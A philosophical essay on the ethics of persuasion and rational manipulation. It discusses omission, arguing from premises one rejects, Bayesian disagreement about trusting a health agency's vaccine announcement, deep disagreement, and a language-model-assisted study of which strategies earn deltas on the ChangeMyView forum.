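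Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defends epistemic paternalism, doubts that it threatens autonomy in the cases that interest him. Jurors and drug researchers want true beliefs as a means to something else, such as justice or public safety. He cites Joseph Raz's view that paternalism does not interfere with autonomy when it affects only things that everyone values as means. Breakey replies that the question is how people value their own thinking, and that people plainly value making up their own minds. He allows that jurors and drug researchers may care above all about getting the answer right, but they would then agree to rules that restrict what they see. Bob has not agreed to any such rules, and few people discuss the ethics of abortion with a friend just to get the correct answer.

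Someone might object that Breakey makes too much of an omission, since advertisers use jingles and attractive models, and people wear make-up and perfume, without giving anyone reasons. William Schrier defended rhetoric along these lines in 1930. Breakey answers that people can anticipate such influences and step back to think more objectively. Anna has interfered with the reasoning Bob would use if he stepped back, and he has no reason to expect it.

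Bob is also responsible for his own beliefs and could look for evidence elsewhere, but he doesn't know that anything is missing. Similarly, a liar isn't excused because the victim could have checked the facts.

A more serious objection is that true beliefs are valuable and can do good. Breakey concedes that rare, urgent cases with very high stakes might justify rational manipulation, but denies that ordinary good consequences are enough. This reply assumes that Bob has something like a right to the evidence, so it is only as strong as the arguments from consent and autonomy. Independently of those arguments, Breakey points out that Anna's excuse requires her to be right about both abortion and Bob, and that people tend to overestimate their own rationality and think others are easily fooled.

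### What Anna would want to know and what Bob would want to know

Anna's case distinguishes the two accounts only if Testimonial Honesty permits what she does. Everything she tells Bob is true, so the main question is whether the facts she leaves out are relevant. Under Dowding and Oprea's rule of thumb, Anna should ask what she would want to know herself. She would not want to know these facts, because she thinks they only seem to bear on the ethics of abortion, so the rule allows her to leave them out.

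On an endorsement-based account, what matters is what Bob would want to know, and he would want the facts. This is where the two accounts differ. If the persuader and her target agree about what counts as evidence, it doesn't matter whose wishes she consults. Rational manipulation arises only when they seem to disagree, because it requires the persuader to know of something that she considers misleading but suspects the target would consider important.

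Dowding and Oprea could interpret their rule more generously and require Anna to imagine making the decision with Bob's outlook. She would then want the facts, but she would be asking what Bob would want, which is the endorsement-based question.

The ban on hiding one's intentions might condemn her instead. Bob knows that Anna wants to persuade him, but not that she intends to keep certain facts from him. But the ban might then also condemn persuaders who leave things out to avoid overwhelming people, since they rarely announce it, and Dowding and Oprea allow such omissions. Dowding and Oprea could reply that Anna's omission is different because she is worried about the conclusion Bob would draw. But a biologist might leave creationist arguments out of a public lecture because of the conclusions some listeners would draw, and this would hardly be deceptive, since nobody expects a biologist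 to present those arguments.

Dowding and Oprea could distinguish Anna from the biologist only by considering what listeners expect, or at least what the persuader thinks they expect. The test would still concern the persuader's intentions, but she could not apply it without thinking about the target's point of view.

### Arguing from premises one does not share

The atheist in the table uses reasoning from conjecture, an idea from political philosophy. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) asked how citizens with irreconcilable religious and philosophical doctrines could justify laws to one another. He answered that on fundamental political questions they should give reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, rather than simply appeal to the whole truth as they see it.

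Some people think their doctrine gives them no reason to accept a reasonable view of justice. Rawls suggested that others could argue from what they believe or conjecture the doctrine says, and try to show that it is compatible with such a view. For example, someone might suggest to a believer that the principle of toleration expresses the limits God sets on human liberty. The speaker offers this as a ground for toleration that the believer could accept without giving up the faith, and does not assert that it is true.

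Rawls insisted that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative". The speaker has to explain her intentions openly and say that she does not assert the premises. Her purpose is to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be her own as well as the other person's. So sincerity here means being open about what one is doing. Suitable Reasons is stricter, because a persuader who rejects the reasons she offers cannot meet its standard by saying so.

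The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman developed Rawls's idea of conjecture and defended it against the objections that it is insincere, that it amounts to cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's doctrines. According to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, he also holds that insincere public officials disrespect the people they govern and help to corrupt public deliberation. He can consistently hold this view and defend conjecture only if a person can argue sincerely from premises they don't believe.

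Baldwin Wong sets out conditions for honest conjecture, in which people argue from the other side's beliefs without sharing them. Conjecturers must disclose their own beliefs, including their rejection of the other side's, and their purpose in arguing this way. They must also be genuinely open to revising their views, even to abandoning liberalism. Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, connect these conditions with Schwartzman's discussion of sincerity and disclosure. Wong's example is Bernie Sanders's 2015 speech at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders made clear that he was a secular Jew, then quoted the New Testament to argue that Christians should see income inequality as one of the greatest moral issues of the time.

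Stevens and Clayton accept Wong's conditions in principle, but their practical objection is that listeners will not always believe a speaker meets them. Believers may suspect that someone so keen to change their politics cannot read their scripture fairly. They may also find it arrogant of an outsider to explain their own faith to them, and if the speaker admits to thinking their beliefs false, the argument may seem even less sincere. Stevens and Clayton would therefore leave most of this persuasion to people who share the faith.

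Under the endorsement condition, we assume that the listener knows how and why the speaker is arguing, so suspicions based on a mistake about either do not count. A listener who knows this may still have other objections. Stevens and Clayton mention Roman Catholics who defer to the Pope on theological and moral questions. These Catholics may give very little weight to an atheist's interpretation of scripture, however honest she is, so they might not endorse her attempt to persuade them with it.

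A speaker who admits that she rejects the premises may still use them unfairly. Suppose she quotes only the verses that favour redistribution, though she knows of others that her audience would consider important evidence against it. She would be treating her audience much as Anna treats Bob, even if she began by saying that she was an atheist.

### The teetotaller's advice

Whitfield considered conjecture acceptable if the speaker was open about it. Dowding and Oprea think acceptability depends instead on whether the speaker considers the reason suitable. In their example, a teetotaller recommends a microbrewery's beer to a friend. He must not pretend to drink, but people have no general duty to mention that they belong to Alcoholics Anonymous whenever the conversation turns to beer.

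This seems right about the teetotaller, who accepts the reason he gives. The example would become real conjecture if he saw nothing morally better about small breweries but knew that his friend did. He could tell her that this is the beer for her because she cares about small businesses, and she would have no complaint. If he said instead that small breweries were more ethical, she would take this as his own opinion and might give it extra weight. He offers a reason he rejects in both versions, but he misleads her only in the second.

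Dowding and Oprea might answer that he does meet Suitable Reasons in the open version, because he is claiming only that his friend's values favour the microbrewery, and he has good reasons to believe this. This answer works for someone who only wants to show another person what follows from their beliefs, but not for the atheist, who wants her Christian friend to support toleration. If her friend agreed that his faith implied toleration and then gave up that part of his faith, she would have shown him what followed from his beliefs but failed to persuade him.

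The atheist is a good test of whether Suitable Reasons adds anything to honesty, because she means well and admits that she rejects the premises. It is hard to say what she has done wrong, since her friend can check whether the conclusion follows, ask what she believes, and decide how far to trust an outsider's reading of his religion.

*Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017) goes further and argues that speakers need not believe even the ordinary informative statements they make. On this view, speakers must help their audience believe what they judge the audience to be warranted in believing, given the audience's outlook. An endorsement-based account can agree that speakers need not share the belief, but it adds that they must disclose that they don't if this would affect how much weight the listener gives to what they say.

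### Devil's advocates and advisers

A devil's advocate rejects the conclusion as well as the premises, and Whitfield saw no way for Dowding's original account to accommodate this. Yet a committee that asks a member to attack its favourite plan knows that she may not believe what she says, and wants to hear it anyway. The other members would object only if she left them believing something she thought was false. If her speech convinces them to drop a plan that she considers good, she should tell them before they vote that she still supports it.

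Philosophers often do something similar without announcing it. When everyone knows that a question divides the experts, someone who defends an answer may be claiming only that it is defensible. She does not have to believe the answer to be sincere, but she can still be insincere if she considers it hopeless.

Dowding and Oprea make an exception for the financial adviser who doesn't suggest lucrative fossil-fuel investments to an environmentalist client, on the grounds that she is acting as the client's representative. An endorsement-based account needs no exception, because the client would approve of the omission. The adviser and Anna both leave out something they know, but the adviser leaves out an option that the client's own values rule out, while Anna leaves out facts that are relevant by Bob's standards. The client wouldn't approve of every omission, though, and would want to know if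 the adviser expected a greener fund to lose half its value.

### Roles and expectations

Breakey's condition of innocent expectations explains why some one-sided persuaders don't manipulate anyone. People expect politicians and salespeople to argue for one side, though not to lie. In a quarrel, each person is openly trying to win. Nobody expects a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories. A listener who knows that the case is one-sided can allow for this, look elsewhere or walk away.

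Some roles are less clear. An op-ed writer may have an obvious political slant, but she has no duty to defend a particular side, and fair-minded commentators do discuss evidence against their own views. Patients expect a doctor to focus on medical science, but because the doctor needs their informed consent, they may also expect to hear anything they would consider relevant. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect more frankness from him than from other salespeople. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible in all these cases, because a persuader can believe her role is obvious when the listener has reason to see it differently.

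A writer has more excuse for leaving things out than someone in conversation, since she can't address every reader's concerns. She loses that excuse if she leaves out something she knows her typical reader would consider important, for fear of losing that reader's agreement.

Roles create further cases in which the target would endorse a method that fails Suitable Reasons. A defence lawyer may use arguments that do not convince her, and jurors can endorse this because they know that another lawyer will argue the opposite and a judge will enforce the rules. But people can expect one-sidedness without endorsing it. A car buyer has nobody in the showroom to argue against the purchase. He may expect the seller to keep quiet about the car's faults, and so give the sales pitch less weight, but still reasonably resent the silence. His expectation weakens the charge that the seller misled him, but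 doesn't show that he would endorse the seller's silence.

Breakey also imagines a listener who can't tell science from pseudoscience. The listener has good reason to expect a scientist to discuss only scientific evidence, but he can't see that reason himself, so he may resent her silence about matters he considers relevant. Breakey thinks she is not manipulating the listener, though he might believe she is. It is less certain whether she meets the endorsement condition, because by the listener's own standards she has left out evidence.

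### Whether both conditions are necessary

Neither kind of account implies the other. Anna can be sincere by her own standards while using a method that Bob would reject, and the atheist can use a method that her friend would endorse without meeting Suitable Reasons. But the endorsement condition implies most of what Testimonial Honesty requires, because people trying to find something out don't normally approve of lies, or of hidden motives that would affect how much they trust the persuader. The exceptions are arrangements such as the rules of evidence in court, where people can approve in advance of not hearing everything.

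To respect someone's epistemic agency, a persuader must therefore be honest, and must judge what honesty requires partly by what the other person would want to know. She does not have to accept the reasons she offers. This holds even in cases like that of James, who argued his cousin Jacques into suicide, where Suitable Reasons might still seem necessary. Suppose James had admitted that he stood to inherit and hoped Jacques would die. Jacques might still have wanted to hear the best arguments against God's existence, and might even have endorsed how James presented them. James would have acted terribly because he was trying to bring about his cousin's death, not because he failed to respect him as a thinker.

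Suitable Reasons is more useful as a default. When someone offers a reason, listeners normally assume that the speaker accepts it and may give it more weight as a result. If the speaker doesn't accept it, she should say so, unless her role already makes this clear. Mara could therefore tell Theo what all ten neighbours said even if she thought their stories were worthless as evidence, as long as she also told him she thought so.

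## Why different ways of reasoning make the test hard to apply

Mara's choice of the happiest story was an easy case, because she and Theo agree that a hand-picked report is weaker evidence than one found by chance. She could predict his objections by asking what she would object to herself. This method fails when two people disagree about what counts as evidence or how much weight it deserves.

Mara then has three options, and each has a problem. She can argue by her own standards, which Theo does not endorse. She can argue by his standards, which she thinks are unreliable. Or she can try to change his standards, but then it is unclear which standards should decide whether she did so respectfully.

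### Arguing by the persuader's standards

Suppose a health agency announces that the vaccine is safe, and that Mara and Theo were both 50 percent confident of this beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that each should have afterwards. Where S is the claim that the vaccine is safe and E is the announcement:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | not-S) × P(not-S)]

Mara and Theo start with the same prior, so the difference between them comes entirely from the likelihoods, P(E | S) and P(E | not-S), which are the probabilities that the agency would make the announcement if the vaccine were safe and if it were not. Mara thinks the agency would very probably vouch for a safe vaccine and would seldom vouch for an unsafe one. Theo suspects that agencies are keenest to reassure people when they have something to hide.

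| | Chance of the announcement if the vaccine is safe | Chance of the announcement if it is unsafe | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Theo | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Theo, if he came to accept 0.30 in place of 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Theo has taken the announcement into account, and his arithmetic is correct. If he had thought the agency would say the same thing whatever the facts, his two likelihoods would have been equal and he would have stayed at 50 percent. More evidence of the same kind would widen the disagreement. If a second agency independently said the same thing, and Mara and Theo judged it as they had judged the first, she would be about 99 percent confident and he would be about 31 percent confident. But if Theo changed his mind about a single number, as in the bottom row, the same announcement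 would reassure him instead of worrying him.

Mara and Theo could agree about how agencies behave. Suppose both think that an honest agency would declare a safe vaccine safe 99 percent of the time and would never declare an unsafe one safe, while a dishonest agency would declare a safe vaccine safe 56 percent of the time and an unsafe one safe every time. If Mara is 90 percent sure that this agency is honest and Theo is only 10 percent sure, they get the likelihoods in the first two rows, after rounding. The announcement would begin to reassure Theo if he thought the agency was more than about 31 percent likely to be honest.

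Whole populations may divide in this way. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) discuss the September 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford accused US Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault, and he denied it. In a poll beforehand, 42 percent of respondents were unsure whom to believe. Days after the testimony, only 22 percent were unsure, but 73 percent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 percent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. These figures fit the idea that people interpreted the same testimony through different background beliefs, but they also fit the idea that undecided people simply sided with their party.

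By one definition, Mara doesn't give Theo a reason when she cites the announcement. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, hold that A gives B a reason to believe something if and only if B would recognise it as a reason when reasoning consistently from B's own epistemic and logical principles. When Theo reasons consistently from his view of the agency, the announcement counts against the vaccine.

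Mara does not wrong him by telling him about the announcement and explaining why she trusts it, since he can listen, disagree and continue his own inquiry. But her argument will probably fail, and if it succeeds, she should wonder why. He may have given in because she repeated the same point ten times, and he would not endorse yielding to repetition as a way of finding out about vaccines.

She might therefore prefer not to mention the announcement, but this would be worse. Keeping quiet for fear of misleading Theo would be rational manipulation, like Anna's treatment of Bob, unless he had reason to expect it. The case is unusual because she would be hiding the evidence that convinced her.

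### Arguing by the target's standards

Suppose Theo knows eleven people who have had the vaccine, and none of them has come to serious harm. How much this shows depends on how common serious harm would be if the vaccine were unsafe. Let a safe vaccine be one that seriously harms 1 person in 100,000, and an unsafe vaccine one that seriously harms 1 in 1,000. The probability that all eleven people escape harm is then:

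- (1 − 1/100,000)^11 ≈ 0.9999 if the vaccine is safe
- (1 − 1/1,000)^11 ≈ 0.989 if it is unsafe

The first figure is only about 1.01 times the second. Someone who began at 50 percent should therefore end at about 50.3 percent. To reach 90 percent by this method, Theo would need about 2,200 unharmed acquaintances.

He finds the stories much more convincing than that. If he gives each of the eleven stories the weight he gave the happy neighbour's report, and treats them as independent, his confidence should rise from 50 percent to more than 99 percent. That weight would be reasonable if the worry were that the vaccine makes half of its recipients ill, and eleven stories are good evidence against that. But they are almost no evidence against the rare and serious harm Mara is thinking about.

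She therefore can't sincerely tell Theo that the stories he would find convincing are strong evidence. She can honestly tell him the stories and add that she thinks they prove almost nothing about rare harms. He might disregard her warning and accept the vaccine anyway.

Even so, she would be helping him rely on a method that would probably have reassured him about a dangerous vaccine too, since all eleven people would have escaped harm about 99 times in 100. Being right this time would make him more confident in the method next time. Cardiff University's post on epistemic style warns that adopting someone else's way of handling evidence can amount to giving in to bad habits, or to "condescending manipulation" by someone who will stoop to anything to win agreement. Mara's warning to Theo weakens the charge of manipulation, because she hasn't pretended to be impressed, but it does less to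 answer the charge that she is encouraging a bad habit.

It is also not obvious that Theo endorses what Mara is doing. The endorsement condition counts only standards he would keep after they were challenged. He would surely go on listening to people who have had a vaccine, but he might not go on believing that eleven healthy acquaintances can rule out a harm that strikes one person in a thousand if someone showed him the arithmetic. Mara's use of the stories respects his standard if we describe it as listening to first-hand reports, but exploits a mistake if we describe it as treating a dozen reports as enough. Whitfield's puzzle about how specific a common reason has to be therefore applies to standards too.

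### Trying to change the target's standards

Mara could try to convince Theo that a dozen stories are too few. I suggested earlier that a teacher can introduce a new standard in small steps, each of which the learner can assess by standards he already has. This works only if the two share enough standards to start from. In a *deep disagreement*, people also disagree about the standards that would settle their dispute. *The Problem of Deep Disagreement* describes people who disagree about the facts and about how best to get evidence, and who have no way to settle the latter independently of their dispute.

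Much of the discussion goes back to *On Certainty*, a collection of notes Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote shortly before his death in 1951. Wittgenstein thought that people can ask questions and have doubts only because they exempt some propositions from doubt, and he compared these propositions to the hinges on which a door turns. He imagined meeting people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. We could give them reasons to prefer physics, but he wrote that "at the end of reasons comes *persuasion*," and gave the example of missionaries converting people. By persuasion he meant what happens after reasons run out, which is nearly the opposite of rational persuasion.

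In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, Fogelin (2005) develops these remarks into a thesis about argument. People in an ordinary argument rely on many shared beliefs and preferences that they never mention. Suppose one person wants to leave the fishmonger until last, and another replies that the ice cream will melt unless they go to the supermarket last. They can settle the matter because they know the same roads and both want the ice cream to stay frozen. They also share ways of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, and Fogelin thinks we would dismiss anyone who asked why we trust record books at all.

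On Fogelin's account, a disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between these underlying commitments. This can happen even when neither person is biased, inconsistent or stubborn. Two people may agree about when a fetus develops a heartbeat and about the sanctity of human life, and still disagree about abortion because they disagree about the moral status of the fetus. If they state their commitments openly, each commitment turns out to belong to a system of beliefs and ways of living that support one another. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such disagreements, because the conditions for argument are missing.

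Theo asks whether health agencies can be trusted, a question nobody asks about baseball record books. But agencies have sometimes failed badly, so his question is not bizarre, and Mara could try to answer it. This suggests that his distrust is not part of a framework beyond argument. A more exact definition of deep disagreement also supports this conclusion.

Lynch and Silva define deep disagreement in terms of epistemic principles, which say that a given way of forming beliefs is reliable. One person, S1, is in a deep epistemic disagreement with another, S2, just in case:

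1. S1 uses an epistemic principle to reach true beliefs in some domain;
2. S2 rejects that principle as a reliable guide in that domain;
3. S1 has no further principle, independent of the disputed one, with which to show that it is reliable.

Lynch and Silva give the example of two women looking at a lake. Susan trusts her senses and believes the lake is there. Sally has the same experience but concludes that there is no lake and that she is living in a simulation, though she always acts as if the lake were there. Susan could point out that her senses have been right many times before, but she knows this only because she has relied on her senses. The philosopher William Alston thought that such a circular argument could still justify Susan's own belief. Lynch and Silva accept that he may be right about ordinary cases, but they argue that the circular argument is useless for rationally persuading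 Sally, who could defend her own method in the same way. They also think nobody could blame Susan if the encounter made her less confident in her senses.

By this definition, Mara and Theo probably do not disagree deeply. She trusts controlled trials and he does not, but they both rely on memory, counting and ordinary generalisation from experience. She may be able to use these to show him why trials are informative without assuming that they are.

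Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, thinks that scepticism about vaccines can be deep even when people share this much. Some children first show signs of autism soon after a vaccination. An inexperienced researcher might find these cases unsettling but let senior colleagues correct her. The committed sceptic treats these cases as the model of what evidence is, and thinks any theory that makes them irrelevant must be missing something. The scientist can't correct the sceptic by appealing to a neutral idea of evidence, because they disagree about what counts as evidence. At most, each can explain why their idea of evidence makes sense alongside everything else they believe and do.

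Wee distinguishes deep disagreement from an ordinary dispute by asking whether someone excludes a kind of evidence or only gives it less weight. Doctors who complain that medicine relies too much on statistics and too little on clinical judgement are still arguing within science, but a sceptic who holds that statistics are irrelevant to vaccines is not. We should also expect the sceptic to disagree with scientists on related topics. *Belief beyond reason* similarly describes typical deep disagreements as systematic, because people also disagree about the reasons each offers, and persistent, because they still disagree after both have offered them.

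Theo interprets official evidence differently but does not exclude it, since he would change his mind if he came to trust the agency. Mara may struggle to tell the difference, because someone who thinks trials are worthless can say much the same things in conversation as someone who thinks companies have corrupted these particular trials.

Several philosophers reject Fogelin's pessimism. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that people can resolve deep disagreements rationally, partly because suspending judgement can count as a resolution. Henderson (2020) replies that this addresses only one reading of Fogelin, and that another is mainly about the role of common ground in argument. Common ground is the more pressing problem for a persuader, because if Mara and Theo both suspended judgement about the vaccine, they would no longer disagree,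 but she would not have persuaded him that it was safe. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, works through cases, mostly from Wittgenstein, in which reason helps resolve a deep disagreement. Wee also expects rational means to work sometimes, though not the ordinary ones of citing evidence and giving justifications.

The endorsement condition requires approval by standards that the person already had. If some disagreements are as deep as Fogelin thinks, then in those cases the person's standards support no step towards different ones, and nobody could respectfully persuade the person to adopt them. This result is uncomfortable because the condition would protect someone who grew up with terrible standards as firmly as someone with good ones.

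This seems tolerable if such cases are rare, and Fogelin denies that deep disagreements must be common. The person could also still change, since people sometimes acquire new standards by taking a job, moving to another country or falling in love, without anyone trying to persuade them.

### Epistemic styles

Most people's ways of reasoning differ less than Susan's and Sally's. *Epistemic Styles* offers a way to describe these smaller differences. It defines an epistemic style as a way of interacting with evidence that expresses a unified set of epistemic parameters, which are settings that affect how a person gathers and responds to evidence.

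One such parameter is how much evidence someone needs before changing their mind. A determined person and a defeatist may start out equally confident of success, but the defeatist gives up hope after one setback. Another is how a person balances gaining true beliefs against avoiding false ones. Some people would accept 101 new true beliefs if 100 false ones came with them, while others would rather learn nothing. People also differ in whose word they trust, and in whether statistics or personal testimony persuades them more. In Bayesian terms, a style of reasoning can determine someone's likelihoods, as Theo's distrust of agencies does in the calculation above.

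A style combines many of these settings. The historian Richard Hofstadter described a "paranoid style" in American politics, marked by suspicion and conspiratorial fantasy. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins writes that Black feminists in the United States typically treat lived experience as a criterion of credibility and test knowledge claims through dialogue. Members of the online rationalist community aim to reason by Bayes' theorem, read statistics eagerly and treat personal testimony with scepticism. "Style" is a purely descriptive term, so we can understand how someone's conclusions follow from their settings without thinking the settings are good.

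Reasoning styles can also vary within one person, unlike fixed character traits. The same person may handle evidence one way at work and another among friends, and people tend to be more exploratory in a good mood and more critical in a bad one. This flexibility is promising for a persuader, but it creates a problem for the endorsement condition, which depends on a person having one set of standards to consult.

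Suppose Theo checks service records and accident statistics before he buys a car, but asks his friends before he takes a medicine. If Mara shows him vaccine statistics, her method might meet his standards for cars but not his standards for medicines. We could count only the standards he normally uses for medicines, but then Mara could never respectfully persuade him to judge medicines the way he judges cars. We could instead count any standard he sometimes uses, but then she could wait until he is cheerful and less critical, and claim that he endorsed whatever he accepted.

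It seems better to ask which standards he would endorse if he noticed the difference. He might decide that he had been careless about medicines. He might also have a good reason for treating the two cases differently. For example, nobody he knows has experience with a thousand cars, but many people he knows have had the vaccine. Mara can't assume that he would resolve the conflict as she would.

### Predicting what another person would endorse

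The same difficulty affects every use of the condition. Mara has to work out Theo's standards from what he says and does, and she uses her own way of reasoning to guess what he would endorse.

Mara has noticed, for instance, that he believes his neighbours and not the agencies. He may trust people he knows well, or he may trust people who have nothing to gain. Both explanations fit everything she has seen. He would believe a cousin who works for the company that makes the vaccine if the first is right, but discount what the cousin says if the second is. Without further evidence, she will probably choose the explanation that seems more sensible to her.

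Mara must also predict which of Theo's standards would survive a challenge nobody has made yet. She finds the calculation about rare harms decisive, so she will expect him to as well. He might instead ask where the harm rates came from and learn that the agencies had supplied them. She may see this as an evasion, though by his standards it is an obvious question. The surer she is of her own standards, the more of his she will expect him to abandon, and the more freedom she will think she has. She can make this mistake just by misjudging how the actual Theo would reply, even if she never imagines an ideal Theo who knows everything.

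Knowing Theo's style would reduce the problem but not remove it. *Epistemic Styles* accepts that predictions based on style are fallible, because a style usually allows several responses to the same evidence. Someone with a paranoid style may also be too tired to come up with a conspiracy theory. The paper leaves open how to use knowledge of someone's style respectfully.

Theo could correct a wrong guess, but only if Mara takes his correction seriously. In *Rules of Engagement*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti observes that people tend to treat unfamiliar ways of thinking as signs that something is wrong with the thinker, and then stop seeing the person's behaviour as an expression of agency. Bortolotti and other researchers analysed video recordings of young people talking to mental health practitioners in British emergency services. Many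 of the practitioners listened well, but some dismissed or misconstrued what the young people told them, and so risked missing information they needed. Mara could make a similar mistake if she took Theo's objections as further symptoms of his distrust and so ignored the best evidence she has about what he would endorse.

Noggle's worry about using the target's standards is therefore more serious than it first appeared. Even a careful persuader, when she makes mistakes, will tend to overestimate how acceptable her methods are to the person she wants to persuade.

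### What changes minds on an online forum

Studying what has changed people's minds before might improve these predictions. ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, explain their reasoning and invite others to contest it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta. Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) used the forum to study persuasion in *Winning Arguments* and found that success depended partly on when someone joined the discussion, how much back-and-forth there was, and how the language of a reply related to that of the original post.

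Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia returned to the same collection, which has 3,051 original posts and 293,297 comments by 34,911 people. They cut each discussion off at a random point and asked versions of Llama 3, a language model, to rate from 1 to 10 how likely the poster was to change their mind. Separately, they used language models to label the strategies in each reply, and grouped about 1,700 short descriptions into ten categories. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether the strategies predicted deltas. In the best-performing model, five of the ten had a statistically significant association:

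| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

A positive coefficient means that replies using the strategy were more likely to earn a delta. Attempts to establish credibility made no significant difference (+0.07). The sizes of the coefficients are hard to interpret because this statistical model multiplies each strategy by the language model's forecast. If the coefficient for concession applies to that product, conceding a point multiplied the odds of a delta by about 1.5 when the forecast was 50 percent, and by about 2.4 when it was close to 100 percent.

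In one discussion, the poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one with lower pay. An unsuccessful reply began by telling the poster what was wrong with this way of thinking. The reply that earned a delta first agreed that more money makes people happier up to a point, then argued that beyond that point loving your work matters more. Its writer added that they had once turned down a better-paid job.

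In a shorter paper from the same study, *Change My View* (2026), Freeborn and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which evidence affects a claim P only through a background belief M, such as the belief that a source is reliable. After two people have seen the same evidence, the gap between their confidence in P is:

[Pr(P | M) − Pr(P | not-M)] × the gap between their confidence in M

They infer that people who start closer on M will end closer on P, and that concessions help by bringing people closer on M.

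The inference needs qualifying, because a pair of people who start closer together can end further apart than another pair who see the same evidence. Suppose the evidence is nine times as likely if M is true. Two people who start at 90 and 50 percent on M end at about 99 and 90 percent, which is 9 points apart. Two people who start at 50 and 20 percent end at about 90 and 69 percent, which is 21 points apart. The final gap does shrink if one person starts closer to the other and the other's starting point stays the same. But when Mara concedes a point to Theo, she is the one who moves, and her move doesn't change how he responds to evidence. Her concession can change his mind only by altering something he believes, such as how far he can trust her. The model also can't reproduce the disagreement over the agency's announcement, because in the model both people always move in the same direction.

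The data have limits too. The researchers checked a sample of 200 replies by hand and found the labels for concession and challenge convincing and those for empathy less so, but had not finished a formal check. The label for logic and evidence may cover replies that merely mention evidence, so its negative coefficient doesn't show that good arguments backfire. The researchers had not controlled for the topic, the length of the reply or its place in the discussion. The language model's forecasts were a weak control for what people had said, since even after adjustment they scored slightly worse than the simple reference forecast. Concession might also go with success because people have less of their opinion to change when a reply grants most of it.

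More importantly for the ethics of persuasion, the study measures what changes people's minds, not whether they were persuaded respectfully. A delta shows that a poster changed their view, and perhaps that they were grateful, but not whether the poster knew how and why the other person had chosen their words, or would have approved if they had known. Freeborn and colleagues warn that people could use models that predict persuasion to manipulate others. The posters had also asked strangers to challenge their opinions, which Theo has not done.

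Suppose Mara begins by telling Theo that health agencies have made serious mistakes. If she believes this, she gives him something true to weigh and shows that she has thought about his reasons. If she has never doubted the agencies and concedes the point only because concessions help persuade people, she deceives him about her view to win his trust. Either reply could earn the same delta on the forum.

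## What a persuader can do when standards differ

To decide how to treat Theo, Mara needs to know more than what tends to change people's minds, because the same concession can be honest or deceptive. For each method open to her, she also needs to know whether she could use it sincerely, whether he would endorse it, and what downsides it would have for them.

### Stating the difference openly

Mara could tell Theo where they disagree. She thinks the agency would seldom vouch for an unsafe vaccine, while he thinks it would do so readily. She also thinks that eleven healthy acquaintances aren't enough to rule out a rare harm. She could then leave the decision to him. She would have offered only reasons she accepts and hidden nothing, so she would meet the conditions of both kinds of account.

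She still has to describe Theo's standard fairly, in terms he would recognise as his own view. If she says that she goes by evidence while he goes by gossip, she is judging his standard while pretending to describe it.

The main drawback is that he may not change his mind. McKenna reports that researchers disagree about whether science communication works when it simply provides arguments and data. Critics such as Kahan say it often fails, particularly where misinformation and polarisation are common. Others, including Coppock, think it can work if communicators use it properly.

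Openness may be the right choice even when it fails to persuade. Williams-Jones (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy*, criticises the habit of valuing public trust mainly because it makes people comply with policies, and argues that transparency is primarily an obligation to the public. Similarly, Mara owes Theo an honest account of her reasons whether or not it leads him to get vaccinated. She can leave the choice to him without being neutral, and if he asks what she would do in his place, she can tell him.

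### Looking for a standard both accept

Mara and Theo disagree about the agency, but they may agree about how to judge a source. Most people trust a weather forecaster more after a run of correct forecasts. Mara could therefore suggest that they compare the agency's past statements with what happened afterwards.

A good record could make Theo trust the agency much more. He thinks it is only 10 percent likely to be honest. On the figures used earlier, honest agencies declare safe vaccines safe more often than dishonest ones do, so three independent cases in which the agency declared a safe vaccine safe would raise his estimate to about 38 percent, and six would raise it to about 77 percent. After six such cases, the new announcement would increase his confidence in the vaccine from 50 to about 80 percent, instead of reducing it to 40.

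A bad record would matter even more. Those figures assume that an honest agency never vouches for an unsafe vaccine, so a single clear failure would convince Theo that this one was dishonest. But real agencies make honest mistakes, so Mara and Theo would need to agree, before looking at the record, on how many mistakes and what kind they would expect from an honest agency. Otherwise each could adjust the standard to suit what they found.

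Theo must also be able to check the record for himself, which he can't do if all the statistics come from the agency. He could check the agency's claims about common side effects. If it said that half of recipients would have a sore arm, he could ask his eleven acquaintances. But accuracy about sore arms is only weak evidence of honesty about rare and serious harms. In Gorin's Trust Me case, the man made claims that were easy to check so that his victim would later believe a lie.

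Comparing records passes both tests if Mara presents the failures along with the successes. She may lose the argument by doing this, because the full record could strengthen Theo's distrust or weaken her own trust.

Some people can explain away any evidence against their beliefs. In *Ethics and Epistemic Hopelessness*, Fritz (2020) imagines Prudence, who grew up in a cult whose religious text says that the Earth is flat. The cult has a story that discredits every source that contradicts the text. Prudence could read an astronomy textbook attentively, reason correctly from what she already believes, and conclude that the textbook is wrong.

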